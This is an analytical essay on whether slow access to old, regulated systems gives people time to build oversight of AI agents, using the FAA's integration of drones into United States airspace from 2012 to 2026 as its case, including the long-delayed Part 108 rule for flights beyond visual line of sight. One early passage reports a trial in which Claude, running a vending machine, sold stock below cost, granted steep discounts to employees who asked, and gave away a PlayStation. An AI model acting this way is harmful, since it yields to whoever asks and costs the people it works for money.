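# Legacy infrastructure as a brake on AI agents, and what the integration of drones into national airspace shows

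## The argument that old systems give people time to oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions in other systems, with little human direction. Agents now write software, carry out business tasks and run personal errands. For anything consequential, they usually have to work through existing systems, such as a bank's payment system or a hospital's patient records. Many of these systems are old and heavily regulated, and newcomers need a long time to get access. Some people find this reassuring because if agents must wait years for access, governments and companies have years to learn how to watch and control them.

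How reassuring the wait is depends on how long it lasts, which uses of AI it holds back, and what people do in the meantime. The history of drones in the United States is one way to check this. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, to bring drones into the national airspace. As of December 2026, the FAA has not finished.

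### Terms

Official and academic definitions of an AI agent mostly agree. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, sets four tests. The system must work with minimal supervision. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means that it can reliably make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program, such as a search engine) without step-by-step instructions. It must have write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them, and it must cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. A system that picks a restaurant, books the table and moves a meeting to make room for dinner probably qualifies,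 but a chatbot that only recommends the restaurant does not.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a well-known trial in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit, choosing the stock, setting prices and managing the inventory. Claude found specialty drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but they came from actions Claude had already taken, whereas a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it.

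A legacy system is an old system that is still in daily use, that others depend on, and that is costly or risky to replace. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 such systems in *Information Technology* (2025). One of them, a Treasury system that supports tax processing, is 59 years old and runs partly on COBOL, a programming language that fewer and fewer people know. Federal agencies have no common definition of "legacy". NASA considers how critical, obsolete, expensive and secure a system is, while the Department of Defense counts a system as legacy when it is due to be retired within three years. The department's definition fits poorly with its own 60-year-old contract management system, for which GAO found no modernization plan.

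Integration means making a new technology work safely alongside and through existing systems. A shop that buys a new card reader has to connect it to the till, the bank and the bookkeeping before it can take a payment, and has to show the staff how to use it. AI developers often use the word more narrowly. For Bengio and colleagues, "system integration" means combining a model with other software, such as content filters and a user interface, to make a finished product. The wider sense matters here because existing systems may not be ready for the finished product.

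Certification is formal approval, before use, that a product or operator meets a stated standard. For example, people must pass a driving test before they get a licence. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a driver dents a parked car and owes its owner the cost of the repair. Automation makes it less obvious who should pay. According to *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for AI in physical machines, some self-driving car laws make the manufacturer or fleet operator liable while the car drives itself.

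Oversight is how people see, check, stop and correct what an autonomous system does. A bank oversees payments when it spots an odd transaction, holds the money, texts the customer and reverses the charge if the customer did not make it. A stricter form, called human in the loop, requires a person to approve each action before the system carries it out.

Invention also differs from deployment, the point at which someone puts a system into operational use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology" whose transformative effects will take decades, separates the stages in a set of slides. He treats large language models as an invention and an AI code editor as an innovation, meaning a product built on the invention. Diffusion is the spread of such products through society, and it can require changes to organizations, business models, laws and norms. Researchers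 use benchmarks to measure what a method can do, and surveys and economic indicators to measure whether people use it. A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a system is in use anywhere. The argument about legacy systems concerns the deployment lag, which is the time between a system becoming able to do a task and actually doing it in the world.

### The national airspace system and its newcomer

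The United States national airspace system, as described in FAA's *National Airspace System*, includes controlled and uncontrolled airspace over land and ocean, along with airports, navigation equipment, charts, rules, procedures and staff. It covers more than 29 million square miles, mostly over ocean. For fiscal year 2024, FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025) lists 19,482 airports, 313 federal control facilities, 264 contract towers and 14,264 controllers. Typically, an airport tower directs an airliner's departure, then hands it to a facility that manages climbing and descending traffic. That facility hands it to a series of regional centers for the cruise, and the sequence runs in reverse for the landing. The FAA (2026) reported more than 17 million flights in 2025, its busiest year in more than 15 years.

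A 2026 FAA forecast groups drones with "new entrants" and defines an unmanned aircraft system as a remotely piloted aircraft together with its ground control station and communication links. With no pilot on board to see and avoid other aircraft, drones need another way to do so. They are an imperfect stand-in for AI agents, however, because many of today's drones involve no AI and have limited autonomy, as *Embodied AI* cautions. Their history is better evidence of how an old system treats a newcomer than of how it treats machine judgment, and it may understate the difficulty of integrating AI agents. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025) explains that regulators have traditionally assessed drones on mechanical reliability, operator training and the stability of the communication link. Behavior that a machine has learned from data does not fit neatly into any of those categories.

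Drones have to join an airspace system that is old as well as crowded. After an aging air traffic control system failed in 2023 and shut down the national airspace, the FAA assessed all 138 of its control systems. It judged 51 of them unsustainable and another 54 potentially so, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2025). GAO also found that the FAA's modernization projects can take an average of more than 12 years to complete once planned.

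Finally, drones need a regulator's approval. The FAA has admitted them in phases since Congress gave it the task, and its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency as still working toward full integration. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final rule for flying drones beyond their operators' sight was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, with a December deadline approaching. Delay should help oversight most in a case like this, where an autonomous technology is entering an old, shared system and a regulator can refuse it. If delay did not help much here, it is harder to expect it to help where one of those conditions is missing.

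### The argument in five premises

The belief that slowness is protective is common, though its holders seldom spell it out. *The deferral trap*, a paper on how institutions adopt AI, describes the attitude as one of moving slowly, studying the risks and waiting for governance frameworks to mature. The paper calls this instinct understandable but incomplete. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has put forward a more active version, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports: while the technology is at an early stage, policymakers and the companies building agents have a "window of opportunity" to build the infrastructure for governing them. (The paper accepts the need for that infrastructure but objects to letting the companies own or operate it, because of the conflict of interest.)

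Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents need existing systems to do consequential things.
2. Old technology, certification and liability make that access slow.
3. The delay covers the deployments that could do serious harm.
4. People use the time to build oversight.
5. The delay is long compared with the speed of AI progress.

Therefore, people will have working oversight before AI agents are in a position to do serious harm.

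The premise about access follows almost directly from what an agent is, because a model without write access to any system can only produce text for a person to act on. Whoever controls the payment system or the patient records can slow agents down by refusing that access or granting it on conditions.

The claim that access is slow covers several causes that work in different ways. Old technology holds agents back because engineers have to connect to it or replace it. Certification holds them back because an authority has to approve them first. Liability can deter a company even when no rule prevents deployment, since the company may have to pay for any harm. *Embodied AI* warns that uncertainty about how courts would apply product liability law could discourage even beneficial deployments. Learning also takes time. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher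 Ajeya Cotra sets out the reasoning: developers need to test a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions to find its failures, but they have to wait for that data, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects.

The premises from the third onward are much more disputed. Even a long average delay is little evidence of which uses are delayed. Hospitals might take ten years to adopt a technology while a more dangerous use of it starts immediately. Outsiders also have difficulty checking which uses are delayed. Staufer and colleagues, for instance, included only publicly available products in their index, so even a careful census of agents can miss those that companies use only internally.

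The fourth premise is about human conduct, which delay does not guarantee. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes how overseers may not know what companies have deployed (observational lag), may lack the lines of accountability needed to respond (institutional lag), and may help affected workers and regions too late (distributive lag). To address observational lag, the paper proposes requiring large deployers to file regular, standardized reports on which systems they run, where, and for how many hours. It argues that overseers will stay behind without such reports. Extra time does not solve this problem by itself, because an agency that cannot track deployments in the first year may still be unable to in the tenth.

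The last premise depends on how quickly agents change compared with the systems they need to access. Twelve years is a long time to replace a radar display, but it may not be a long time for oversight if agents change greatly over those years. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If capability grows at anything like that rate, the agent that finally gets access may be very different from the one overseers began preparing for.

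A hypothetical case shows how much the argument depends on its last three premises. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to order medicines. The agent can't do this without the pharmacy's thirty-year-old ordering system, and the engineers, the regulator and the insurer together take four years to give it access. So far the case fits the argument, because the agent needs the old system and getting access is slow.

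Now suppose that an online supplier takes orders from anyone with a credit card, and a careless customer lets the same kind of agent buy dangerous drugs there. The hospital's four-year delay protected only its own patients, because it did not cover the harmful deployment. Or suppose there is no such supplier, but nobody at the hospital decides who will review the agent's orders or builds a way to halt them. On the first day of access, the staff know no more about supervising an agent than they did four years earlier. Or suppose the staff design a sound procedure, in which a pharmacist checks each of the forty or so orders that the agent proposes every day. Four years later, the agents on sale place thousands of orders a day across several hospitals, and the procedure no longer suits them.

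In every version of the story, the old ordering system slowed the agent, but neither the hospital nor the public ended up with adequate oversight. The premises can also be partly true. A delay might cover most dangerous uses but not all, or people might use half the time well. The conclusion would then be weaker but would not fail entirely.

### How drones differ from software agents

Drones differ from AI agents in several ways that could weaken any lesson drawn from them. First, a drone is a physical object that someone has to manufacture, buy and launch. The FAA requires operators of nonrecreational small drones to register every aircraft individually, and they have registered more than a million since 2016. An AI agent has no airframe to count, and its operator can start another copy whenever there is computing power to run it. Many different products can also use copies of the same model.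 Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on three families of models.

People can see and hear a nearby drone, and a rule known as Remote ID requires most drones that must be registered to transmit their identity and location in flight. Operators may fly those without the equipment only inside designated areas. Software agents mostly have no equivalent, and most of those in the index do not disclose by default, either to users or to third parties, that they are AI. A clerk who receives an agent's email, or a website operator who receives its order, may be unable to tell it from a person's.

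Drones and AI agents also differ in who controls their access. A drone operator in the United States deals mainly with one federal regulator, whose authority covers the whole national airspace, while an agent works through accounts, websites and databases that belong to many organizations, each with its own access rules. Responsibility for an agent's actions is also divided, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. One company may supply the model, another may build the agent on top of it, and a third may deploy it.

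AI agents can also improve faster than drones. Drone makers update their software, but a longer range or a better sensor usually requires new hardware, which owners have to buy. The developer of an AI agent can replace the underlying model and change the behavior of every hosted copy at once. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 were released or received major new agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers have tended to write rules for products that change little after approval. Gardhouse and colleagues find that assumption in the European Union's AI Act, which treats a system's risks as relatively stable over time.

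## How drones were admitted to United States airspace, 2012 to 2026

The FAA has admitted drones one kind of flight at a time. Since 2016 it has had a general rule for small drones that stay within their operators' sight. Flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) still required individual permission in December 2026. Delivery companies, pipeline inspectors and rescue services have the most to gain from BVLOS flights, since a drone that has to stay in view cannot go far.

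### The first exemptions and the small-drone rule

Congress gave its 2012 order in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which set a deadline of September 30, 2015. Section 333 offered some operators a quicker route. According to the Federal Register (2026), the section directed the Secretary of Transportation to determine whether certain drones could fly safely in the national airspace and what kind of approval they would need. The FAA issued its first approval under Section 333 in 2014.

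These exemptions freed operators from some of the rules for ordinary aircraft, but they came with conditions. For example, operators had to keep the drone within their line of sight and to maintain and inspect it, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA (DOT OIG, 2016). By 2016, the FAA was receiving more than 100 reports of drone sightings a month, mostly from pilots.

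Registration of small drones followed in 2015, according to the timeline in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). That August, a few weeks before Congress's deadline, the Federal News Network piece *Dr. Gerald Dillingham* (2015) reported a GAO finding that the FAA was making progress. When the deadline passed, companies still needed individual exemptions to fly.

The FAA published Part 107, its general rule for small drones, in June 2016. The rule took effect on August 29, according to the trade magazine GPS World. It let companies use drones weighing less than 55 pounds for routine work without seeking an exemption. The operator must see the drone well enough to know its location, altitude and direction of flight, watch the surrounding airspace for traffic and hazards, and give way to all other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). In effect, the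 rule relies on the operator's eyesight to prevent collisions, which works only at short range.

Part 107 left out some of the flights that companies wanted most. DOT OIG singled out flights beyond line of sight and over people, which the industry valued highly but which carried more risk. Operators could apply for a waiver to make these flights under stated conditions. By 2020 the FAA had granted nearly 4,000 waivers of all kinds, and about a fifth of those granted to organizations went to first responders, GPS World reported. FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* found that many applications were two sentences or less, too little for the agency to judge the risk.

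In 2021 the FAA expanded its small-drone rule to allow routine flights over people and at night. Operators who met its conditions no longer needed a waiver for those flights, but they still needed one to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

### Pilot programs and a committee

The FAA also ran programs to test more complex flights. The first, the UAS Integration Pilot Program, began in 2017 and lasted three years. State, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies, and the FAA was to use their experience to write new rules. DOT OIG (2022) concluded that the program had made progress but had not fully met participants' expectations, partly because of poor coordination between FAA offices and staff turnover. The auditors could not say when BVLOS flights would become economically viable across the country.

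In October 2020 the FAA started a successor program, BEYOND, to move drone companies from flying under waivers to flying under established rules. It was a four-year program, but Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that Congress added a second phase, which runs until 2029.

In June 2021 the FAA convened a committee to advise it on a general BVLOS rule. Its members included the delivery companies Amazon Prime Air and Wing, aviation associations, and public interest groups. The committee delivered its report in March 2022. The report's 70 recommendations became the basis of the FAA's proposal, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

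While the FAA worked on the rule, it approved more ambitious flights case by case. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described three approvals from that September. Phoenix Air Unmanned could inspect power lines and pipelines beyond its operators' sight, uAvionix could test software for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and UPS could fly deliveries using surveillance equipment on the ground instead of safety observers along the route. In July 2024 the FAA for the first time let several companies fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace, in North Texas. The companies used a shared traffic management system to keep their drones apart. Under this arrangement, the FAA sets the rules and the operators coordinate their own flights with help from outside software suppliers.

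### The Part 108 rule and its missed deadlines

The general BVLOS rule, known as Part 108, has been late at almost every stage. The FAA had hoped to propose it in fall 2023 but then moved the target to August 2024, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Washington View* reported from an industry symposium. David Boulter, the FAA's acting head of aviation safety, said there that the agency had already produced "a couple thousand pages" of regulation that year and that the "pipeline is only so big".

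In May 2024, Congress passed the FAA Reauthorization Act, which gave the agency four months to propose a rule and another 16 months to finish it. The FAA missed the first deadline, September 16, 2024 (Commercial UAV News, 2025). On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the policy site PolicyRisk, required a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240 days, or by February 1, 2026. The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, nearly 11 months after the Act's deadline and more than three years after the committee's report.

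The final rule has also been delayed. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on which aircraft has to give way and how aircraft should make themselves electronically visible, two contested parts of the proposal. On July 10 it sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules before publication. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) described this as one of the last stages in the process. The rule was still under review at OIRA five months later, and *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 8 that the FAA had missed its December 7 statutory deadline.

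| Deadline | Source | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2015 | 2012 Act | Integrate civil drones | Incomplete in December 2026 |
| September 16, 2024 | 2024 Act | Propose a BVLOS rule | Proposal published August 7, 2025 |
| July 6, 2025 | Executive order | Propose a BVLOS rule | Proposal published August 7, 2025 |
| February 1, 2026 | Executive order | Issue the final rule | Missed |
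| December 7, 2026 | 2024 Act | Issue the final rule | Missed; under White House review on December 8 |

At present, a company that wants to fly BVLOS has to apply for a waiver or exemption and explain how its drones will detect and avoid other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, it could fly routinely after showing that its systems meet set safety standards and getting approval for the area where it wants to fly. The rule would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their cargo, which is 24 times the Part 107 limit (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Flights would start from designated sites with controlled access and stay at or below 400 feet (FAA, *BVLOS Fact Sheet*).

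Responsibility would also move from the individual pilot to the company. The people flying the drones would no longer need a pilot's certificate. Instead, the company would train them, appoint an operations supervisor to answer for safety, and assign flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. CSIS regards the rule as an early test of whether the United States can safely let autonomous systems use shared infrastructure at scale.

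The drone industry has complained about the delay for years. Testifying to Congress in 2025 for the trade association AUVSI, Robbins listed the rule on flights beyond visual line of sight among several areas of "slow progress". When the December 2026 deadline arrived, the association said operators had built their plans around it. The government argues that a hasty rule could do lasting damage. A senior Transportation Department official, quoted in FedScoop's *Beyond visual line-of-sight*, said the aim was to avoid a rule that favored established companies or locked in a particular technology. Private pilots' groups worry that the proposal would make some crewed aircraft give way to drones.

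Integration will remain incomplete after the rule is published. Industry officials told Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November 2026 that the rule would be a starting point for commercial operations at scale. Companies would still have to win approval under it.

### Growth without a general rule

Drone use grew quickly while the rule was pending. According to GAO, the FAA forecast in 2025 that the commercial fleet would exceed one million drones by the end of that year and reach 1.18 million by 2029. The FAA expected the recreational fleet to grow much more slowly, from 1.87 million to 1.93 million.

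The figure of one million is a forecast, and registration figures from around the same time are much lower. AVweb's *DoT Inspector General To Audit FAA Efforts On Drone Integration* gives more than 369,000 registered commercial drones at the end of 2023, and Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* gives more than 430,000 in 2025. The more than one million registrations since 2016 presumably include many drones that have since crashed or gone out of use, so the number still flying is uncertain, though it has clearly risen.

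The number of BVLOS waivers has also grown. By October 2024 the FAA had issued 190 of them to 134 operators, from public universities to energy companies, according to a June 2025 Inspector General's audit summarized in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025). GAO counted more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025.

The published waiver counts are inconsistent, so they do not establish that waivers increased fivefold in 14 months. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* reports an AUVSI count of 203 BVLOS waivers in 2024 alone, more than the Inspector General found for all years up to that October. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* reports 657 active waivers in July 2025, up 88 percent in a year. That implies about 350 in mid-2024, which is also well above the Inspector General's figure. AUVSI and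 the Inspector General were probably counting different things, but AUVSI's own figures still show rapid growth.

The Inspector General reported that FAA "approvals" for BVLOS operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. Commercial UAV News was wrong to treat these as waivers, because the same audit found only 190 waivers by late 2024. The FAA also gave permission through operating certificates for air carriers and exemptions from regulations other than the small-drone rule, which the waivers covered. One permission may have led to many approvals, for example for separate flights or locations, but neither McNabb nor Unmanned Airspace explains what the auditors counted as one approval. The figure is good evidence that the FAA was allowing much more BVLOS activity, but it does not mean that 26,870 companies, or even 26,870 drones, had permission to fly out of sight.

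Farming is a clearer example of growth through exemptions. By April 2024, the FAA's exemptions for agricultural work covered 38 drone models, and its timeline shows more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators in 2025. Crop-spraying drones are relatively easy to regulate because each works over one field at a time, usually with few people below. A delivery drone crossing a town flies over more people and may encounter more aircraft.

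### Most BVLOS flights still had a human observer

Someone is usually watching a drone even when it flies beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). On many of these flights, visual observers on the ground watch for trouble in the pilot's place. FedEx worked this way at Memphis airport, where, according to the FAA, it obtained permission in 2022 to fly BVLOS with observers across the whole airfield.

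BEYOND was meant to get companies past this stage. One of its targets was for each lead participant to complete eight BVLOS flights without an observer in a single month, and more in later months. Three of the eight lead participants partly met it. Only one achieved what the auditors considered scalable flying without observers. As a group, participants met or exceeded only one of the program's six operational targets. Behm (2026), as acting head of the Inspector General's office, repeated the finding to Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, but acknowledged that the FAA had approved increasingly complex operations.

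At the time of the audit, BEYOND participants had flown more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, of which fewer than 763, or about 2 percent, had no visual observer. The first phase ended with 48,383 BVLOS flights out of 70,563, according to Unmanned Airspace, and the U.S. Department of Transportation gives matching round numbers. Two other FAA partnership programs recorded 85,753 flights, 94 percent of them BVLOS and all with an observer. Across the three programs, fewer than one in 160 of the roughly 125,000 recorded BVLOS flights had no observer.

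These records may undercount BVLOS flights without observers. One operator told the auditors that its BVLOS flights had no observers, although the FAA's data showed that they did. Two participants flew 95 percent of BEYOND's BVLOS flights, so if the FAA misrecorded either participant's flights, the true share could be far above 2 percent. The zero for the other two programs also looks odd given that UPS received permission in 2023, although UPS may not have used it. The auditors found other errors, including operators that the FAA had listed under the wrong program.

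Even a correct figure would overstate how many flights were fully autonomous, because a drone with no observer along its route may still have a pilot at a screen. GAO visited one company whose staff sit in an operations center, track nearby aircraft electronically and direct the drones away from them. Some drones can avoid other aircraft on their own, and GAO met with a company that has FAA approval for such a system. In many cases, though, a person still decides what the drone should do.

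Observers are expensive, so a company that has to post them along every delivery route saves little by replacing the van with a drone. Several BEYOND participants told the auditors that the need for observers undermined the business case. The participants had a strong incentive to fly without observers but mostly did not manage it. All of the lead participants blamed the lack of a traffic management system for drones, along with other technological obstacles. Half also said that the program's targets did not suit the operations they had proposed.

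### Whether the airspace or the regulator set the pace

The delay might have come from the difficulty of the problem, since American airspace is large and busy and small drones are hard for pilots to see. It might also have come from the FAA's slowness. The distinction matters for the argument about AI agents because a technical obstacle lasts until engineers solve it, while a government can hire more staff or change a procedure whenever it chooses.

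A comparison with another country should help separate the two. The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority collected data on 1,672 BVLOS flights between October 2024 and March 2026, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Most were part of a test program whose members include Amazon, Wing and the police air service. Others took place where crewed aircraft seldom fly, such as around offshore wind farms and along some railways. In a year of more than 450 flights in those areas, one drone departed from its planned route, and none left its approved airspace.

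DroneXL argues that the British regulator has pulled ahead because it gathers flight data in a standard format and quickly turns it into policy. For example, the regulator published a policy on drone test sites in July 2025 and revised it that November. The policy lets the regulator assess a site's risks once, so that each new operator does not have to repeat the work. By contrast, Behm told Congress that the FAA was not using comprehensive agency-wide data to inform its rules.

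Britain had far fewer flights, though, with about 93 a month against about 1,000 a month in the first phase of BEYOND alone, and the United States has only about five times as many people. DroneXL's claim that the FAA has not collected such evidence on the same scale is therefore wrong about the number of flights. A short policy on test sites is also much easier to write than a binding national rule for drones of up to 1,320 pounds. The comparison suggests that a regulator can learn faster from its trials than the FAA did. But Britain, with a smaller airspace and a more nimble regulator, was still mostly running trials in 2026, which counts against blaming the FAA for everything.

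Evidence from the United States implicates the regulator more directly. When GAO followed up on a 2023 report, it found that the FAA still had no guidance clearly explaining how it reviewed requests for advanced flights or which of its offices took part. FAA officials said they had been concentrating on the BVLOS rule. The unfinished rule was therefore also delaying improvements to the review process that companies had to use in the meantime.

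The rise in waivers also suggests that paperwork had been a bottleneck. The airspace did not become much simpler between 2020 and 2025, yet the FAA allowed far more BVLOS flying, and the Inspector General found that the waiver process had "significantly improved" during BEYOND. Better detection equipment may explain some of the increase. The FAA has since begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers faster and with less labor, as the 2025 executive order required. A government can remove a paperwork bottleneck in a year or two, so any delay that depends on paperwork is likely to shrink.

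The FAA says it admitted drones gradually on purpose. Its 2026 strategy report describes a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations supplied data and avoided disrupting other aviation. This fairly describes the order in which the FAA admitted drones, but it does not explain the missed deadlines. The agency itself had hoped to propose the BVLOS rule two years before it did.

The FAA's slowness seems to account for much of the wait for a general rule, but less of the continued reliance on visual observers. BEYOND participants were already working closely with the agency and still lacked the technology to replace observers. Exemptions and waivers meanwhile let simpler uses spread for years, so the delay fell most heavily on flights with the least human supervision. Someone who values delay would want it to fall this way. This pattern held partly because companies could pay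 people to watch the sky instead of relying on autonomy.

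## Why old air traffic technology held drones back

Low-flying pilots avoid collisions mainly by looking out of the window. Under a principle called see and avoid, all pilots must watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them. When two aircraft meet, the more maneuverable one generally gives way. Controllers keep airliners apart, but they seldom do this for crop dusters or gliders.

A drone that flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) with no observers on the ground needs what regulators call detect and avoid equipment. This equipment must detect other aircraft early enough for the operator or the drone's own software to move the drone out of the way.

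Pilots of other aircraft are unlikely to spot a small drone. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modeled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for the kinds hobbyists fly. Encounters are a real possibility because helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, and drones generally have to stay below 400.

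### Four ways to detect another aircraft

Aircraft are easiest to detect when they report their own positions, which they can do by radio using Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with an ADS-B transmitter, called ADS-B Out, gets its position from GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude and speed, while radar updates only every 5 to 12 seconds. Anyone in range can pick up the signal with a receiver, called ADS-B In, which a drone company can put on the drone or on the ground. One company told GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away, which leaves time to change course. Most of the FAA's BVLOS waivers rely on this method.

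Drone operators can also use cameras, microphones or ground radar, which detect aircraft whether or not they broadcast. The FAA has approved each for at least one operator, but all three have gaps.

| Technology | How it detects aircraft | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Receives position broadcasts | Aircraft that do not broadcast, aircraft behind hills, and aircraft with lost or false GPS positions |
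| Cameras | Watch the sky from the drone or from a tripod | Aircraft in cloud or darkness, and aircraft that look like birds |
| Microphones | Match engine and propeller sounds to a library of known aircraft | Aircraft that wind or highway noise drowns out |
| Ground radar | Sends out radio signals and picks up the reflections | Aircraft outside a short range around a fixed site |

Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest approach currently is to combine ADS-B In with one of the other three. FAA officials added that a second sensor would still work if an aircraft's ADS-B failed or someone jammed GPS. One drone company objected that extra sensors add weight, and a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. The objection is reasonable, although the company would also save money by leaving out the extra sensors.

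### Why drones cannot rely on broadcasts

ADS-B would come close to solving the problem if every aircraft used it, but the FAA requires ADS-B Out mainly around major airports and at higher altitudes, which leaves out much of the airspace where drones fly. Gliders and ultralights often have no electrical system to power it. Crop dusters and some helicopters do not need it if they stay low and away from controlled airspace. The FAA can let police and security aircraft turn it off during sensitive missions, and Congress has barred the agency from requiring it on some military aircraft. Some private pilots choose not to install it because they do not want anyone to track them. In 2019 AOPA told the FAA to expect unequipped aircraft for years, perhaps decades.

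Drones could broadcast their positions over ADS-B so that pilots with receivers could avoid them, but FAA rules generally prohibit this because the agency worries that large numbers of drones would saturate the ADS-B frequencies and make the system less reliable for crewed aircraft. The proposed BVLOS rule, Part 108, would keep the ban, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that pilots' groups complained of a "one-way visibility gap", in which drones could detect some crewed aircraft but crewed aircraft could not detect drones.

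Most drones already transmit Remote ID, but it is meant to help police identify a drone and find its operator. The signal uses short-range radio such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A researcher who studied it for use in the air told GAO that some transmitters reached far enough for a pilot to react, while others that also met FAA standards reached only a fraction of that distance.

A cheap beacon would help drones detect aircraft without ADS-B, and the FAA has written a standard for one, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System (TABS). It is meant for gliders, balloons and other exempt aircraft, and drones could detect it with an ordinary ADS-B receiver. No manufacturer has built one, partly because of the development cost. Weak demand is probably another reason. Glider pilots would have to pay for a beacon that no rule requires, and much of the benefit would go to drone companies.

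The FAA has also tested portable ADS-B transmitters that a pilot could carry into the cockpit. In the 2024 tests, the device's position, its orientation and the aircraft's construction could each weaken the signal, and these losses could compound. The devices do not meet the requirements for controlled airspace and would need approval from the Federal Communications Commission.

A drone that is allowed to fly anywhere must therefore be able to avoid the least equipped aircraft it might meet. Even if nine out of ten aircraft in an area broadcast their positions, the drone still needs a way to avoid the tenth, and its operator cannot know in advance where that aircraft will be. Better ADS-B receivers on drones would not help, because the missing equipment is the transmitter on the other aircraft.

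### Who should give way

The FAA proposed to deal with aircraft that do not broadcast partly by changing who must avoid whom. At present, small drones have to yield to all other aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened public comments, explains that Part 108 drones would have "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft. A drone would still have to yield to a crewed aircraft that was:

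- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Class B or C)
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- flying over one of the most densely populated areas.

Anywhere else, the pilot of a balloon or crop duster that was not broadcasting would have to avoid the drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received on the proposal discussed this change.

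A similar idea had already divided the committee that advised the FAA in 2022. AOPA, a member, complained that the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone side and that crewed aviation groups had refused to endorse the result. FAA officials told GAO that the committee's version did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, which might have trouble giving way. The FAA's own proposal added exceptions but kept the basic idea.

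AOPA argues that right of way has always depended on maneuverability, and that many drones can stop, hover or turn abruptly in ways that almost no other aircraft can. It also says it is wrong to give a drone with nobody aboard priority over an aircraft carrying people, especially when the pilot probably cannot see the drone. Aircraft owners, it adds, have had to buy expensive equipment over the decades to keep using the airspace, and drone companies, as the newcomers, should do the same. AOPA (2025) published a joint objection signed by ten organizations, including associations of balloonists, agricultural pilots and parachutists.

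According to Ambrose in *Rulemaking Watch*, many drone operators supported the change because it would reduce their need for expensive sensors. But two trade groups disagreed about the details. The Small UAV Coalition wanted crewed aircraft below 500 feet to lose their priority unless they broadcast. The Commercial Drone Alliance wanted all crewed aircraft below that height to broadcast, and drones to keep yielding to them.

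The two best-known delivery companies also disagreed about sensors. Amazon Prime Air wanted every Part 108 drone to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and pointed out that the same equipment helps drones avoid birds and kites. Wing opposed such a requirement, saying the benefits would not always justify the added weight and complexity. Ambrose notes that companies already flying with detect-and-avoid systems tended to support a requirement, which would presumably cost them less than it would their competitors.

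The pilots' groups have the better safety argument. The proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only around busy airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone might not detect a crop duster, and the crop duster's pilot would probably not see the drone. Changing the right of way does little if neither detects the other. Safety would then depend on the sky being mostly empty. That may be true in many places, but AOPA lists rescue flights, power-line inspections, crop spraying and seaplanes among the many users of low airspace.

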